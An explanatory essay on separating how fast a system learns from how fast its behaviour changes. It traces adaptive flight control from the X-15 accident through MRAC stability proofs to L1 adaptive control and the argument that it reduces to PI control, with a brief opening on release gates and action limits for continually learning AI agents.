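# Separating what a deployed AI learns from how quickly it acts on it

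## What is being separated, and why adaptive control tried it first

A continually learning system keeps changing with experience after deployment. One example is an autopilot that keeps re-estimating how strongly an aircraft responds to its controls. Another is an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages) that keeps notes on old jobs and consults them on new ones. Continual learning helps a system cope with conditions its designers did not foresee. However, the system also drifts away from the version people tested, and it can act on a wrong lesson before anyone has checked it.

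One way to make this safer leaves the learning alone and works on the path from learning to action. The learner is the part of a system that updates estimates, weights or memories from new experience. The acting policy is the part that chooses actions now. In the plainest design nothing stands between them, and each new lesson changes the next action. A decoupling is any arrangement that lets a designer set the speed of learning separately from the speed at which behaviour changes. It can sit in four places:

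- An output filter smooths the learner's contribution to the action signal. A phone's light sensor registers a passing shadow at once, but the screen only drifts towards the new brightness.
- With a slow copy, the acting policy is a running average of the learner, or an older version of it. A chef tries a new variant of a dish every evening while the kitchen goes on cooking from last season's recipe card.
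- A release gate holds learned changes back and lets them through to users in batches that have passed tests. Doctors read new studies every week, but their hospital revises its treatment handbook once a year, after a committee has checked the changes.
- An action limit bounds how far a learned component may move the action away from a trusted baseline. A trainee buyer may depart from a shop's standing order by ten percent and no more, whatever the trainee has come to think about demand.

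These fail in different ways. An output filter or a slow copy only delays a false lesson, which eventually gets through if it persists. A release gate can block it permanently if the tests check for the right thing. An action limit takes effect immediately, but the trainee can still order ten percent too much every week for a year. All of them also hold back correct lessons, which matters most when a sudden change in the world has made the old behaviour dangerous.

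What an AI agent learns after release can end up in its weights, in stored memories or in its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns input into output, and they change only with further training. Stored memories are files or database entries that the agent writes in one session and looks up in another. The context is the text that the model reads before each step, including any notes the agent has left there. A note in the context can affect the next action, but a stored memory has no effect until the agent retrieves it. New weights are the easiest to put behind a release gate, since an operator can test the new model before swapping it in. *Who Governs What an Agent Learns?* (O'Brien, 2026) calls for mechanisms that tie an agent's agency to "an approved world model", which would amount to a release gate on everything the agent takes to be true.

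Aircraft engineers faced this problem in the 1950s. Their version is worth knowing in detail because a single number sets the speed of learning, and we can work out the downside of raising it with fairly simple algebra.

### A feedback loop and its margins

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a furnace or a car. Its state is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment. For a car on cruise control, that can be just the speed. The controller measures the state, compares it with a command, and sends the plant a control signal, which for the car is a throttle setting. The plant's response affects the next measurement, closing the loop.

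Feedback control can overshoot when corrections take effect late. Someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, gets scalded and overcorrects the other way. A longer pipe or larger turns of the tap make the swings worse. A loop's stability margin is how much extra gain (larger turns), phase lag or time delay it tolerates before the swings start to grow.

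Phase lag is delay measured as a fraction of a cycle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. If the parts of the loop add 180 degrees of lag, a correction arrives inverted and adds to the error it was meant to reduce. The phase margin is how many more degrees of lag would bring the total to 180, measured at the frequency where a wave returns around the loop at its original size. A common rule of thumb for aircraft is a phase margin of about 45 degrees.

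A low-pass filter passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. Its bandwidth marks where the weakening begins. In a first-order filter, the simplest kind, a wave whose frequency equals the bandwidth ωc comes out at about 71 percent of its original size. Control loops also have a bandwidth, and Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues stress in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011) that the bandwidth available to any controller is finite. Sensors, actuators and digital computers all add errors, and every plant has fast motions that its model leaves out. Above some frequency, the engineer no longer knows how the plant will respond, whichever controller is used.

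An adaptive controller adds a learner to the loop. The learner changes the controller's settings while the controller runs, and the adaptation gain, Γ, sets how fast they change.

### Autopilots that tuned themselves

A tail surface that bites hard in dense air does almost nothing at the edge of space, so one fixed group of settings suits only a small part of a fast aircraft's flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering use of "adaptation" to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender borrowed the word from biology for a controller that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A year later Whitaker and colleagues published what became known as the MIT rule:

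dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a setting of the controller, e is the gap between what the plant does and what the designer wants, and k sets how fast θ changes. The rule keeps moving θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. This is gradient descent, the same idea that now trains neural networks, applied to a running machine. Engineers soon found that it could make a loop unstable, especially with enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. In 1960 Feldbaum pointed to a conflict that no update rule removes. A controller has to probe its plant to learn about it but act cautiously to keep it steady, and too much of either interferes with the other.

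Engineers flight-tested new ideas quickly, before the theory was ready and with very little analysis. Hovakimyan and colleagues repeat an older name for this period, the "brave era". The US Air Force ran feasibility studies in 1956, tried self-adjusting autopilots in F-94 and F-101 jets, and in 1959 ordered one for the X-15, a rocket plane that reached Mach 6 and altitudes above 350,000 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of that system, starting in December 1961.

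The system raised its own gain, without estimating the aircraft's properties, until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. It then monitored the size of the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it small. Its designers reasoned that the highest gain the loop could tolerate would give the crispest response at every speed and altitude. Much of the time this worked well. NASA judged the aircraft superior to its two fixed-gain sister aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped unwanted motions much earlier in the descent. But the gain drifted above and below the critical value. On a descent from high altitude, slack in the mechanical controls hid the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened and the aircraft needed far less.

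On two earlier flights, this had briefly left the pilots without roll control. A large pilot command saturated the electronics and masked the small, fast oscillation on which the gain adjuster depended. Without that signal, the adjuster raised the gain past the critical value. The actuators hit their maximum rate, and the oscillation then sustained itself. In the terms above, the learner kept updating after it had lost its evidence, and its updates acted directly on the tail surfaces.

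On 15 November 1967 the same aircraft broke up in the air and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the sequence of events. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. He came out of it at 10:34:30 in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

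How much the learning was to blame depends on which event is treated as the start of the accident. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues say the electrical fault set it off, and think the flight was very likely recoverable had ground control aborted at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and its controller and removed 80 percent of the effectiveness of one tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted in heading, spun, and showed the limit cycle in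 its gains. Unlike the real aircraft, it never came out of the spin, so the match is partial. They argue that the fault changed the aircraft's dynamics so much that no value of the adjustable gain would have been adequate. On either account, the adaptive system could not recover the aircraft once conditions were outside the range it was built for.

### A learner with a proof

Theorists responded by asking for proofs of stability before flight. The main product of the 1960s and 1970s was model reference adaptive control, or MRAC, which adjusts a controller so that the plant follows an ideal model. Hovakimyan and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. The plant has one state, x:

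dx/dt = −a·x + b·(u + θ·x)

The control signal is u, the positive numbers a and b are known, and θ is an unknown constant somewhere between −θmax and θmax. The designer would like the plant to behave like an ideal model with state m, which follows the command r smoothly:

dm/dt = −a·m + a·r

If θ were known, the control signal u = −θ·x + (a/b)·r would cancel the unknown term exactly. MRAC uses the same formula with an estimate θ̂ in place of θ, and updates the estimate from the tracking error e = m − x:

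dθ̂/dt = −Γ·x·e

Suppose x is positive and θ̂ is too high. The controller then subtracts too much, x falls below m, e turns positive, and the rule brings θ̂ down. The proof of stability combines the two errors into one quantity:

V = e²/2 + b·(θ̂ − θ)²/(2Γ)

Differentiating V and substituting the update rule cancels the other terms, leaving dV/dt = −a·e². This is never positive, so V cannot grow and both errors stay bounded. A further step shows that the tracking error goes to zero, but the estimate need not reach the true θ.

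The same argument also bounds the error along the way. At the start e is zero and the estimate is off by at most 2θmax. Since V cannot rise above its starting value, the tracking error never exceeds 2θmax/√Γ (taking b = 1). A hundredfold increase in Γ therefore cuts this bound tenfold, and the proof puts no upper limit on Γ, so on paper faster learning is always better.

### What faster learning costs

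The proof assumes that the equation for the plant is exact: no delay in the sensors, no lag in the actuators. To see how much the loop depends on that assumption, Hovakimyan and colleagues simplify once more. They set a = b = 1 and replace θ·x with an unknown disturbance that the controller must estimate and cancel. The learner then just adds up the tracking error over time and multiplies by Γ. Engineers write such an accumulation as Γ/s and this plant as 1/(s+1), so a signal that goes once round the loop meets

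L(s) = Γ/(s(s+1)).

Setting s = jω, with j the square root of −1, gives the response to a wave of frequency ω. The accumulator delays every wave by 90 degrees. The plant adds a lag of arctan ω, which is small for slow waves and approaches another 90 degrees for fast ones. The total lag falls short of 180 degrees by arctan(1/ω). The phase margin is this shortfall at the frequency where the loop gain equals 1, which is where ω·√(ω²+1) = Γ. A larger Γ raises that frequency, which increases the plant's lag and reduces the phase margin.

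| Γ | Frequency where loop gain is 1 (radians per second) | Phase margin (degrees) | Extra delay that destabilises the loop (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 52 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.8 | 0.0010 |

The last column is the phase margin converted into time. For large Γ it is roughly 1/Γ, so learning ten times as fast cuts the tolerance for delay to a tenth. At Γ = 1,000, a delay of one millisecond between sensor and actuator is enough to make the loop unstable. A designer who followed the rule of thumb of at least 45 degrees of phase margin could not raise Γ above about 1.4.

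Raising Γ causes problems well before the loop becomes unstable. After a disturbance, the loop oscillates at a frequency of about √Γ, but the oscillation takes the same time to die away whatever Γ is, so a faster learner goes through many more cycles before it settles. Sensor noise near that frequency reaches the control signal amplified about Γ times. A higher Γ does improve control, because the effect of a slow disturbance on the plant is inversely proportional to Γ.

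This happens because the learner sits directly in the feedback loop. Its output goes straight to the plant, the plant's response comes straight back, and Γ multiplies the signal each time, so Γ sets both the speed of learning and the strength of the feedback. In the fuller version with θ·x, the feedback strength also depends on the steady state x₀. For small deviations around x₀, the same calculation gives Γ·x₀² in place of Γ, so a large command can raise x₀ enough to use up the margin the designer left when choosing Γ.

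### Rohrs's example

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at MIT challenged the whole field over this kind of fragility in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). They examined existing adaptive algorithms on plants with unmeasured disturbances and fast dynamics that the designer's model omits. They proved that the adaptive loop contains two operators of infinite gain, meaning parts that can turn a modest input into an output of unlimited size. The dangerous inputs they identified included sine-wave commands at particular frequencies.

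In the version that later authors reuse, the designer models the plant as 2/(s+1), which is stable under proportional feedback of any strength. The true plant has an additional factor, 229/(s²+30s+229), which hardly affects slow signals but makes the loop unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17. Suppose the command contains a strong wave at about 16 radians per second. At that frequency, the true plant responds to the control signal half a cycle late. No controller setting eliminates the error, so the update rule keeps raising the feedback gain until the loop becomes unstable. A smaller Γ mostly delays the instability.

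When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the paper in a journal, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and a note about the years of discussion the paper had already caused. Hovakimyan and colleagues consider the group's explanation of its simulations incomplete, but they accept the central point that no adaptive algorithm of the time could limit the bandwidth of the loop it was in.

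Most of the repairs that followed targeted the learner. Some researchers added a damping term to the update rule, which pulls estimates back instead of letting them drift indefinitely. Others kept the rule and required commands varied enough to keep the estimates accurate. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit this work with establishing robustness to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Hovakimyan and colleagues, who propose a rival design, object that the damping terms stop the drift but left designers without a formula relating the speed of adaptation to the stability margin. In flight tests in the late 1990s, the US Air Force and Boeing chose the adaptation rate for each flight condition by running many randomised simulations and seeing which rate performed best.

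All of this treats Γ as a compromise, high enough for the controller to learn in time but low enough for the aircraft to remain flyable. L1 adaptive control, the alternative that Hovakimyan's group proposed, keeps Γ as high as the computer allows and puts a low-pass filter between the estimates and the control signal.

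## What the proof behind L1 adaptive control guarantees

Adding a filter to an unmodified MRAC controller would disrupt its learning. The filtered control signal would leave part of the unknown term uncancelled, so the tracking error that MRAC learns from would persist even with a perfect estimate, and the update rule would push the estimate away from the true value. Hovakimyan and colleagues therefore change what the learner compares the plant with before they add the filter.

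### Building the controller

The plant is the one-state example used for MRAC:

dx/dt = −a·x + b·(u + θ·x)

The controller runs a state predictor, which is a copy of this equation with the estimate θ̂ in place of θ:

dx̂/dt = −a·x̂ + b·(u + θ̂·x)

The predictor starts at the plant's measured state and receives the same control signal u. Its state x̂ is a running forecast of x, and the prediction error ε = x̂ − x is the amount by which the forecast is off. The update rule has the same form as in MRAC, with the prediction error in place of the tracking error:

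dθ̂/dt = −Γ·x·ε

A further step, projection, keeps θ̂ inside the known range from −θmax to θmax. When the estimate is at θmax and the rule would push it higher, projection cancels the push, but it leaves moves back into the range unchanged. Practical versions reduce the outward push gradually over a thin band at the edge to avoid an abrupt stop. Since the true θ lies inside the range, projection only blocks moves away from the true value.

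MRAC would now send the signal (a/b)·r − θ̂·x straight to the plant. L1 adaptive control passes it through a low-pass filter C(s) first. With the first-order filter C(s) = ωc/(s+ωc), this amounts to

du/dt = ωc·((a/b)·r − θ̂·x − u)

The control signal continually moves toward the signal MRAC would have sent, at a rate set by ωc. At ωc = 10 radians per second, it makes 63 percent of the adjustment to a sudden jump in that signal in a tenth of a second, but it barely responds to an estimate that jitters hundreds of times a second.

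### A bound that holds under any control signal

Subtracting the plant's equation from the predictor's gives

dε/dt = −a·ε + b·(θ̂ − θ)·x

The control signal has dropped out, because plant and predictor both receive it. The stability argument for MRAC then goes through with ε in place of e, whatever u does. With b = 1, the prediction error therefore never exceeds

2θmax/√Γ

For θmax = 5 and Γ = 10,000 the limit is 0.1.

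This bound limits the forecast error but does not guarantee that the plant stays under control. If a = b = 1, θ = 2 and the control signal stays at zero, the plant's state grows exponentially. The predictor's state grows with it, and the difference between them stays within the same bound while both grow without limit. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, by Cao and Hovakimyan, points this out in the original proof and treats stability as a separate step. A small ε also does not mean that θ̂ is close to θ. When x is near zero, θ̂·x is near zero for any θ̂, so the forecast is good even if the estimate is badly wrong.

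Cao and Hovakimyan also let θ change over time, as long as its rate of change never exceeds some finite d. A moving θ can make the quantity V from the stability proof grow, so the proof now needs projection, which uses the known range of θ to bound θ̂ − θ. For a = b = 1, the argument gives a limit of √((4θmax² + 2θmax·d)/Γ), which faster learning, meaning a larger Γ, reduces. If θ can sweep across its whole range in one second, the 0.1 above becomes 0.14. If it can do so in a tenth of a second, the limit is 0.33.

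### The system that the theorem uses for comparison

Now suppose someone told the controller the true θ but left the filter in place. Hovakimyan and colleagues call the result the reference system. Its control signal is C(s) applied to (a/b)·r − θ·xref, where xref is its state. Writing H(s) = b/(s+a) for the known part of the plant, and starting from rest,

xref = H·C·(a/b)·r + H·(1−C)·θ·xref

The first term is the ideal model's response to the command, smoothed by the filter C. The second is the part of the unknown term that remains after filtering. C passes slow changes and 1−C passes fast ones, so the reference system cancels the slow part of the uncertainty and lets the fast part act on the plant.

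That leftover depends on xref, which in turn depends on the leftover, so there is a feedback loop here that could be unstable. The theory takes its name from the condition that rules this out. The L1 norm of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify the peak of its input. To compute it, one hits the system with a brief kick and takes the area under the absolute value of the response. The L1-norm condition is

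‖H·(1−C)·θ‖ < 1 for every θ in the known range.

A leftover then comes back smaller each time it goes round the loop, and the contributions add up to something finite.

With a = b = 1 and the first-order filter, the norm of H·(1−C) is 0.74 for ωc = 1 and 0.155 for ωc = 10. If θmax is 5, the slower filter fails the condition (5 × 0.74 = 3.7) and the faster one passes (0.77). The lowest bandwidth that passes is about 7.3 radians per second. A minimum bandwidth makes physical sense because, without control, a plant with θ = 5 doubles its deviation every 0.17 seconds, and a filter much slower than that cannot correct the deviation in time.

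The norm condition is stricter than necessary for a constant θ. A direct stability calculation shows that the reference system is stable whenever θ is below 1 + ωc. With ωc = 10, that means any θ below 11, while the norm condition guarantees stability only up to about 6.5. However, the norm condition also covers a θ that varies, and it gives limits on the size of the response.

The real controller differs from the reference system only through errors in the estimate, and these act on the plant through the filter. The distance between the two therefore satisfies

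|xref − x| ≤ ‖C/(1 − H·(1−C)·θ)‖ · 2θmax/√Γ

at every moment, including the first seconds after a sudden change. For θmax = 5 and ωc = 10, the first factor is at most 4.4. The plant then stays within 0.44 of the reference system at Γ = 10,000 and within 0.044 at Γ = 1,000,000.

A similar bound holds for the control signal, at about 4.1 and 0.41 in the same two cases. MRAC has no such bound, because getting from the prediction error to the error in the control signal requires differentiating ε, which can change arbitrarily fast even when it is small. The filter in L1 adaptive control removes the fast changes, which keeps the result finite. For an aircraft, this matters as much as the tracking does, because the control signal drives the tail surfaces.

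### The gap that faster learning does not close

The theorem guarantees closeness to the reference system but not to the ideal model, because the distance from the reference system to the ideal response does not depend on Γ.

Cao and Hovakimyan bound this second distance separately. Let λ be the largest value of the norm in the L1-norm condition. In the one-state example, the reference system stays within λ/(1−λ) times the largest command of the ideal response (as smoothed by the filter). With λ = 0.77 that factor is 3.4, so a controller that passes the stability condition could in principle miss by more than three times the largest command. The error will be much smaller for most commands, but increasing Γ doesn't lower the worst case. The designer has to reduce λ, usually by widening the filter.

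In the paper's design example, the plant has two states and two unknown parameters whose absolute values may add up to as much as 20. The stability condition holds once the bandwidth of a first-order filter exceeds 30 radians per second. The paper sets the bandwidth to 160, which lowers λ to 0.17 and the factor to 0.21, and sets Γ to 10,000. A third-order filter, which cuts off fast changes more sharply, gives λ = 0.40 at 50 radians per second, and the paper uses a Γ of only 400 with it.

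Recent versions keep the same split. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an L1 controller to hold a plant close to an uncertainty-free model, so that a planner working with that model can respect the plant's limits. The planner must keep a margin from every limit equal to the bound on the gap between plant and model. One part of that bound shrinks with faster estimation, another depends on the filter and the size of the uncertainty, and a third comes from disturbances that enter where the controls cannot reach. A feedback design can weaken the effect of those disturbances, but neither faster learning nor a wider filter eliminates it.

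Tao and colleagues also point out that nobody can build the reference system, because that would require knowing the true uncertainty. It exists only for the analysis. Zhao, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Unmatched Uncertainties*, describe it as representing the best achievable performance. That is fair for a given filter, but changing the filter changes the reference system, and the theorem holds whether that system performs well or poorly.

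### The trade-off moves to the filter

To see what a wider filter costs, take the simplified loop in which MRAC ran into trouble: a = b = 1, with an unknown disturbance in place of θ·x. There, a Γ of 1,000 left a tolerance of one millisecond of delay. With the first-order filter in place, a signal that goes once round the loop meets

L(s) = Γ·ωc / (s·(s² + (1+ωc)·s + ωc + Γ))

When Γ is very large and the frequency is well below √Γ, the bracket is almost equal to Γ, and L(s) reduces to ωc/s. The loop gain is then 1 at ωc, where the lag is 90 degrees. That leaves a phase margin of 90 degrees, so the loop can tolerate a delay of about 1.57/ωc seconds, a limit that no longer depends on Γ.

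The gain margin is set at a much higher frequency, near √Γ, where the lag reaches 180 degrees. The loop gain there is ωc/(1+ωc), so the gain can increase by a factor of (1+ωc)/ωc before the loop becomes unstable. The filter leaves a fraction 1/√(1+ωc²) of a disturbance at 1 radian per second uncancelled. The last column of the table returns to the version with θ·x and gives the largest θ that the L1-norm condition certifies.

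| ωc (radians per second) | Gain margin | Delay margin (seconds) | Share of a disturbance at 1 rad/s left uncancelled | Largest θ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 (6.02 dB) | 1.57 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.33 (2.50 dB) | 0.52 | 32% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.10 (0.83 dB) | 0.157 | 10% | 6.5 |
| 30 | 1.03 (0.28 dB) | 0.052 | 3% | 17 |

Designers used to choose Γ to balance performance against margin, and now they choose ωc to do so. An unfiltered learner with Γ = 15 leaves 10 percent of the disturbance at 1 radian per second, as the filtered loop does at ωc = 10, but it tolerates a delay of only 0.067 seconds, less than half of what the filtered loop allows. However, the unfiltered loop tolerates any increase in gain, whereas the filtered one becomes unstable if the plant responds 10 percent more strongly than the predictor assumes. For plants whose response to the controls is uncertain, Hovakimyan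 and colleagues give a fuller version that also estimates the strength of the response.

These margins belong to a linear special case. In the full controller, the estimate multiplies the state, so the loop is nonlinear and has no phase margin in the usual sense. Cao and Hovakimyan, in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, define the delay margin directly as the longest delay at which the closed loop remains stable. Their proof treats the effect of the delay as one more disturbance for the learner to estimate. The loop remains stable if this disturbance stays within the range that projection allows, and a linear system gives a delay for which this condition holds. The result requires a large enough Γ and a wide enough projection range, which the designer sets. For θ = 5 and ωc = 10, the formula gives 0.114 seconds, compared with 0.157 seconds in the table.

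The guarantee is also weaker once there is a delay. Cao and Hovakimyan note that the bounds on the prediction error and on the distance to the reference system no longer apply. The proof then guarantees only that the signals stay finite. A small increase in delay can make performance much worse. In a simulation in *Input-Delay Compensation in a Robust Adaptive Control Framework* (2016), an L1 controller responded satisfactorily with an input delay of 0.06 but oscillated rapidly, with large tracking errors, at 0.07.

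Some plants do not allow a wide filter. An aircraft that pushes its tail down to start a climb sinks a little before it rises, and engineers call a plant that initially moves the wrong way non-minimum-phase. Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan, in *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, prove that for other plants, widening a suitable filter can make the norm in the stability condition arbitrarily small. For non-minimum-phase plants, a wide enough filter makes the reference system itself unstable. They add a second signal path to restore stability, but the norm may then have a lower limit above zero. In their two examples, the same very wide filter gives a norm of 0.0029 for an ordinary plant and 0.67 for a non-minimum-phase one, so the ordinary plant can tolerate an uncertainty more than 200 times as steep.

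There is no general method for choosing the best filter. The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, a page from Hovakimyan's group, identifies this as the theory's open question. The optimisation problem is non-convex, so a search can end at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best available.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

- **The controller measures the whole state.** The predictor needs x, not just some quantity that depends on it. Versions for partial measurements exist, but the University of Illinois page concedes that checking the stability condition is harder there and that some plants get very conservative bounds.
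- **The designer knows how the controls act on the plant.** In the one-state example this means knowing b. Zhao and colleagues allow an uncertain strength for each control, as long as its sign is known and its value lies in a known set. A control that might work in reverse is outside the theorem.
- **The uncertainty has known limits.** The filter design uses θmax, and so does projection. If the true θ lies outside the range, projection holds the estimate away from it and the proof fails at its first step. For general nonlinear uncertainty, Zhao and colleagues require limits on its size at rest, on how steeply it varies with the state, and on how fast it changes over time.
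- **The predictor starts where the plant starts.** This one is easy to relax. Hovakimyan and colleagues show that, for a plant with constant parameters, a mismatched start adds an error that dies away exponentially.
- **The computer is fast enough.** A very large Γ requires very small time steps. Many later designs drop Γ and update the estimate once per sample, choosing the constant value that would cancel the accumulated prediction error by the next sample if nothing else disturbed the plant. Shortening the sample then plays the part of raising Γ. At a sampling time of 0.01 seconds, with a = b = 1, the new estimate is about −100 times the prediction error.
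- **The sensors are quiet.** The basic theorem assumes exact measurements. In the simplified loop, noise near the frequency √Γ reaches the control signal amplified about ωc·√Γ times, which is 1,000 for ωc = 10 and Γ = 10,000. That is a tenth of what the unfiltered learner would pass on, but it still grows with Γ. A second-order filter of the same bandwidth brings it down to about 100 and removes the dependence on Γ.

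The basic theorem also assumes that the model omits no fast dynamics, the same assumption Rohrs and colleagues criticized in MRAC. Hovakimyan and colleagues extend the result to missing actuator dynamics that are stable and belong to a set the designer knows. The filter must then satisfy the norm condition for every member of that set. The designer does not need to know the missing dynamics exactly, but still has to anticipate the kind of error the model contains.

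### What "decoupled" means in this proof

The University of Illinois page says the theory's main contribution is that it "decouples estimation (adaptation) from control (robustness)". The mathematics supports two narrower claims. First, the bound on the prediction error holds for any control signal, so the designer can add a filter without degrading the learning. Second, as Γ increases, the delay margin approaches a positive value that depends on the filter and the plant, whereas in MRAC it shrinks to zero.

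The proof separates the speed of learning from the margins only when learning is fast enough. Only the hardware and the noise limit how large Γ can be, but Γ also has a lower limit. With a small Γ, the distance to the reference system can be large, the delay theorem may not apply, and the speed of learning affects the margins again. The proof therefore doesn't support a design that puts a slow learner behind a fast filter.

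It also concerns how fast the estimate reaches the plant, not whether the estimate is right. If a faulty sensor shifts θ̂ and keeps it there, the control signal follows within a few multiples of 1/ωc, which is a fraction of a second at ωc = 10. Projection limits how wrong θ̂ can become, but any value inside the permitted range can still affect the control signal. In the limit of very large Γ, the behaviour the theorem guarantees depends on the plant, the command and the filter, not on the path the estimates took.

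## Proofs that the filtered controller is nearly a fixed one

If the guaranteed behaviour depends only on the plant, the command and the filter, a controller that learns nothing might be able to produce it. In 2014, Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley, control theorists at the French laboratory CNRS-Supélec, identified one such controller, the PI controller, which is among the most common in engineering.

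A PI controller responds to the present error and to its accumulated sum. In cruise control, the first part presses the accelerator harder the further the car is below the set speed. The second part keeps adding a little more while any gap remains, which holds the speed on a long hill. A gain sets the strength of each part, and neither gain changes while the car drives.

### The unknown term cancels

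Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, start from an identity. In the one-state example with a = b = 1, the L1 controller computes

du/dt = ωc·(r − θ̂·x − u)

Write θ̃ for the estimation error, θ̂ − θ. Splitting the estimate into the true value and the error gives

du/dt = ωc·(r − (u + θ·x)) − ωc·θ̃·x

The plant obeys dx/dt = −x + u + θ·x, so u + θ·x is equal to dx/dt + x. The first expression contains the unknown θ, and the second contains only the state and its rate of change. Swapping one for the other gives

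du/dt = ωc·(r − x) − ωc·dx/dt − ωc·θ̃·x

Adding this up over time gives, apart from a constant that depends on the starting values,

u = −ωc·x + ωc·∫(r − x)dt − ωc·∫θ̃·x dt

The first two terms are a PI controller. Both of its gains equal ωc, which the designer chose, and neither depends on θ. The third term is everything the learner contributes. (Ortega and Panteley write k for ωc and define θ with the opposite sign, so in their rate equation the learner's term is +kθ̃ᵀx, where the ᵀ allows for several parameters.)

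The identity is exact for any update rule and any Γ. It would hold even if θ̂ were random, though the third term would then be large. The plant's motion reflects the combined effect of the control signal and the unknown term, so the controller can respond to that motion directly. It never has to compute dx/dt, because the accumulation turns dx/dt back into x.

The substitution removes the need for θ only if the controller is filtered. Without the filter, the control signal is u = r − θ·x, and the same substitution gives dx/dt + x = r, which describes how the plant should behave but no longer contains u. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?*, prove in general that when the controller measures the whole state, the unfiltered version needs θ, and any filter whose output cannot jump when its input jumps removes that need. When the controller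 measures only one output, only suitably chosen filters remove the need for θ.

For plants with more states, the fixed controller feeds back the last state and accumulates over time a weighted sum of all the states, with weights from the ideal model. When there are two states, a position and its velocity, accumulating the velocity gives the position. The result is a PID controller, which responds to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

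Setting θ̃ to zero turns the L1 controller into the reference system of the previous section. It also leaves exactly the PI controller, so the reference system is the plant under PI control. In this setting, the formula for the reference system can be rearranged so that it doesn't contain θ. Tao and colleagues' remark that nobody can build the system is true of the usual formula, which does contain θ.

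### What happens to the learner's term

Ortega and Panteley's second result is that θ̃·x goes to zero if every signal in the loop stays bounded. The proof reuses V, which combines the squared prediction error ε² with the squared estimation error. For constant θ, dV/dt is −a·ε². V keeps falling while ε is nonzero, but it cannot fall below zero, so a bounded loop settles into motions where ε stays at zero. If ε stays at zero, its rate of change is also zero, so the equation dε/dt = −a·ε + b·θ̃·x gives θ̃·x = 0.

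This step relies on θ being constant. If θ varies, θ̃ changes even when θ̂ is fixed, so V can rise and the learner's term can persist. Ortega and Panteley state all their results for constant θ, but the identity above also holds when θ varies, because its derivation uses the plant's equation one instant at a time.

The product θ̃·x can also vanish because x does. If the command is zero and the controller brings the plant to rest, the learner's term goes to zero however wrong the estimate is. So the second result doesn't show that the L1 controller resembles the PI controller before the plant comes to rest. Cao and Hovakimyan's theorem does show this resemblance when Γ is large. Its bound on the distance to the reference system is also a bound on the distance to PI control, and it holds at every moment, even for a varying θ. Together, the critics' algebra and the proponents' bound support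 the claim that the filtered controller is nearly a fixed one more strongly than either does alone.

The third result is that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller cannot guarantee bounded signals either. Ortega and Panteley argue backwards from boundedness, but a special case shows it more directly. If the estimate starts at the right value and the predictor starts at the plant's state, V starts at zero and stays there, so the estimate never changes and the loop is the PI loop. If that loop is unstable, the L1 controller fails even though its estimate is perfect.

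This rules out a guarantee for every starting point, but the controller can still succeed from some of them. On a plant with two or more states, a wrong estimate can happen to stabilise a loop that the right estimate leaves unstable, and an L1 controller that starts close enough to such an estimate will stay close to it. Nobody would design for that, but it means "always converges to the PI controller" is true only of the vanishing term, not of the loop's whole behaviour.

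### A plant with θ = 5

Take dx/dt = −x + u + 5x with a command of zero. Left alone, the deviation grows as e⁴ᵗ. Under the PI controller, the loop's behaviour follows from the roots of

s² + (ωc − 4)·s + ωc = 0

This is the one-state case of a formula in a companion paper, *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*. Both roots have negative real parts exactly when ωc is above 4, and deviations then die away. The L1-norm condition requires about 7.3.

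| ωc (radians per second) | Size of each swing compared with the one a full cycle earlier | Longest tolerable delay (seconds) | L1 norm (must be below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | grows | none | 1.92 |
| 4.5 | 47% | 0.086 | 1.45 |
| 7.3 | under 1% | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| 10 | negligible | 0.114 | 0.77 |
| 20 | no swings | 0.067 | 0.43 |

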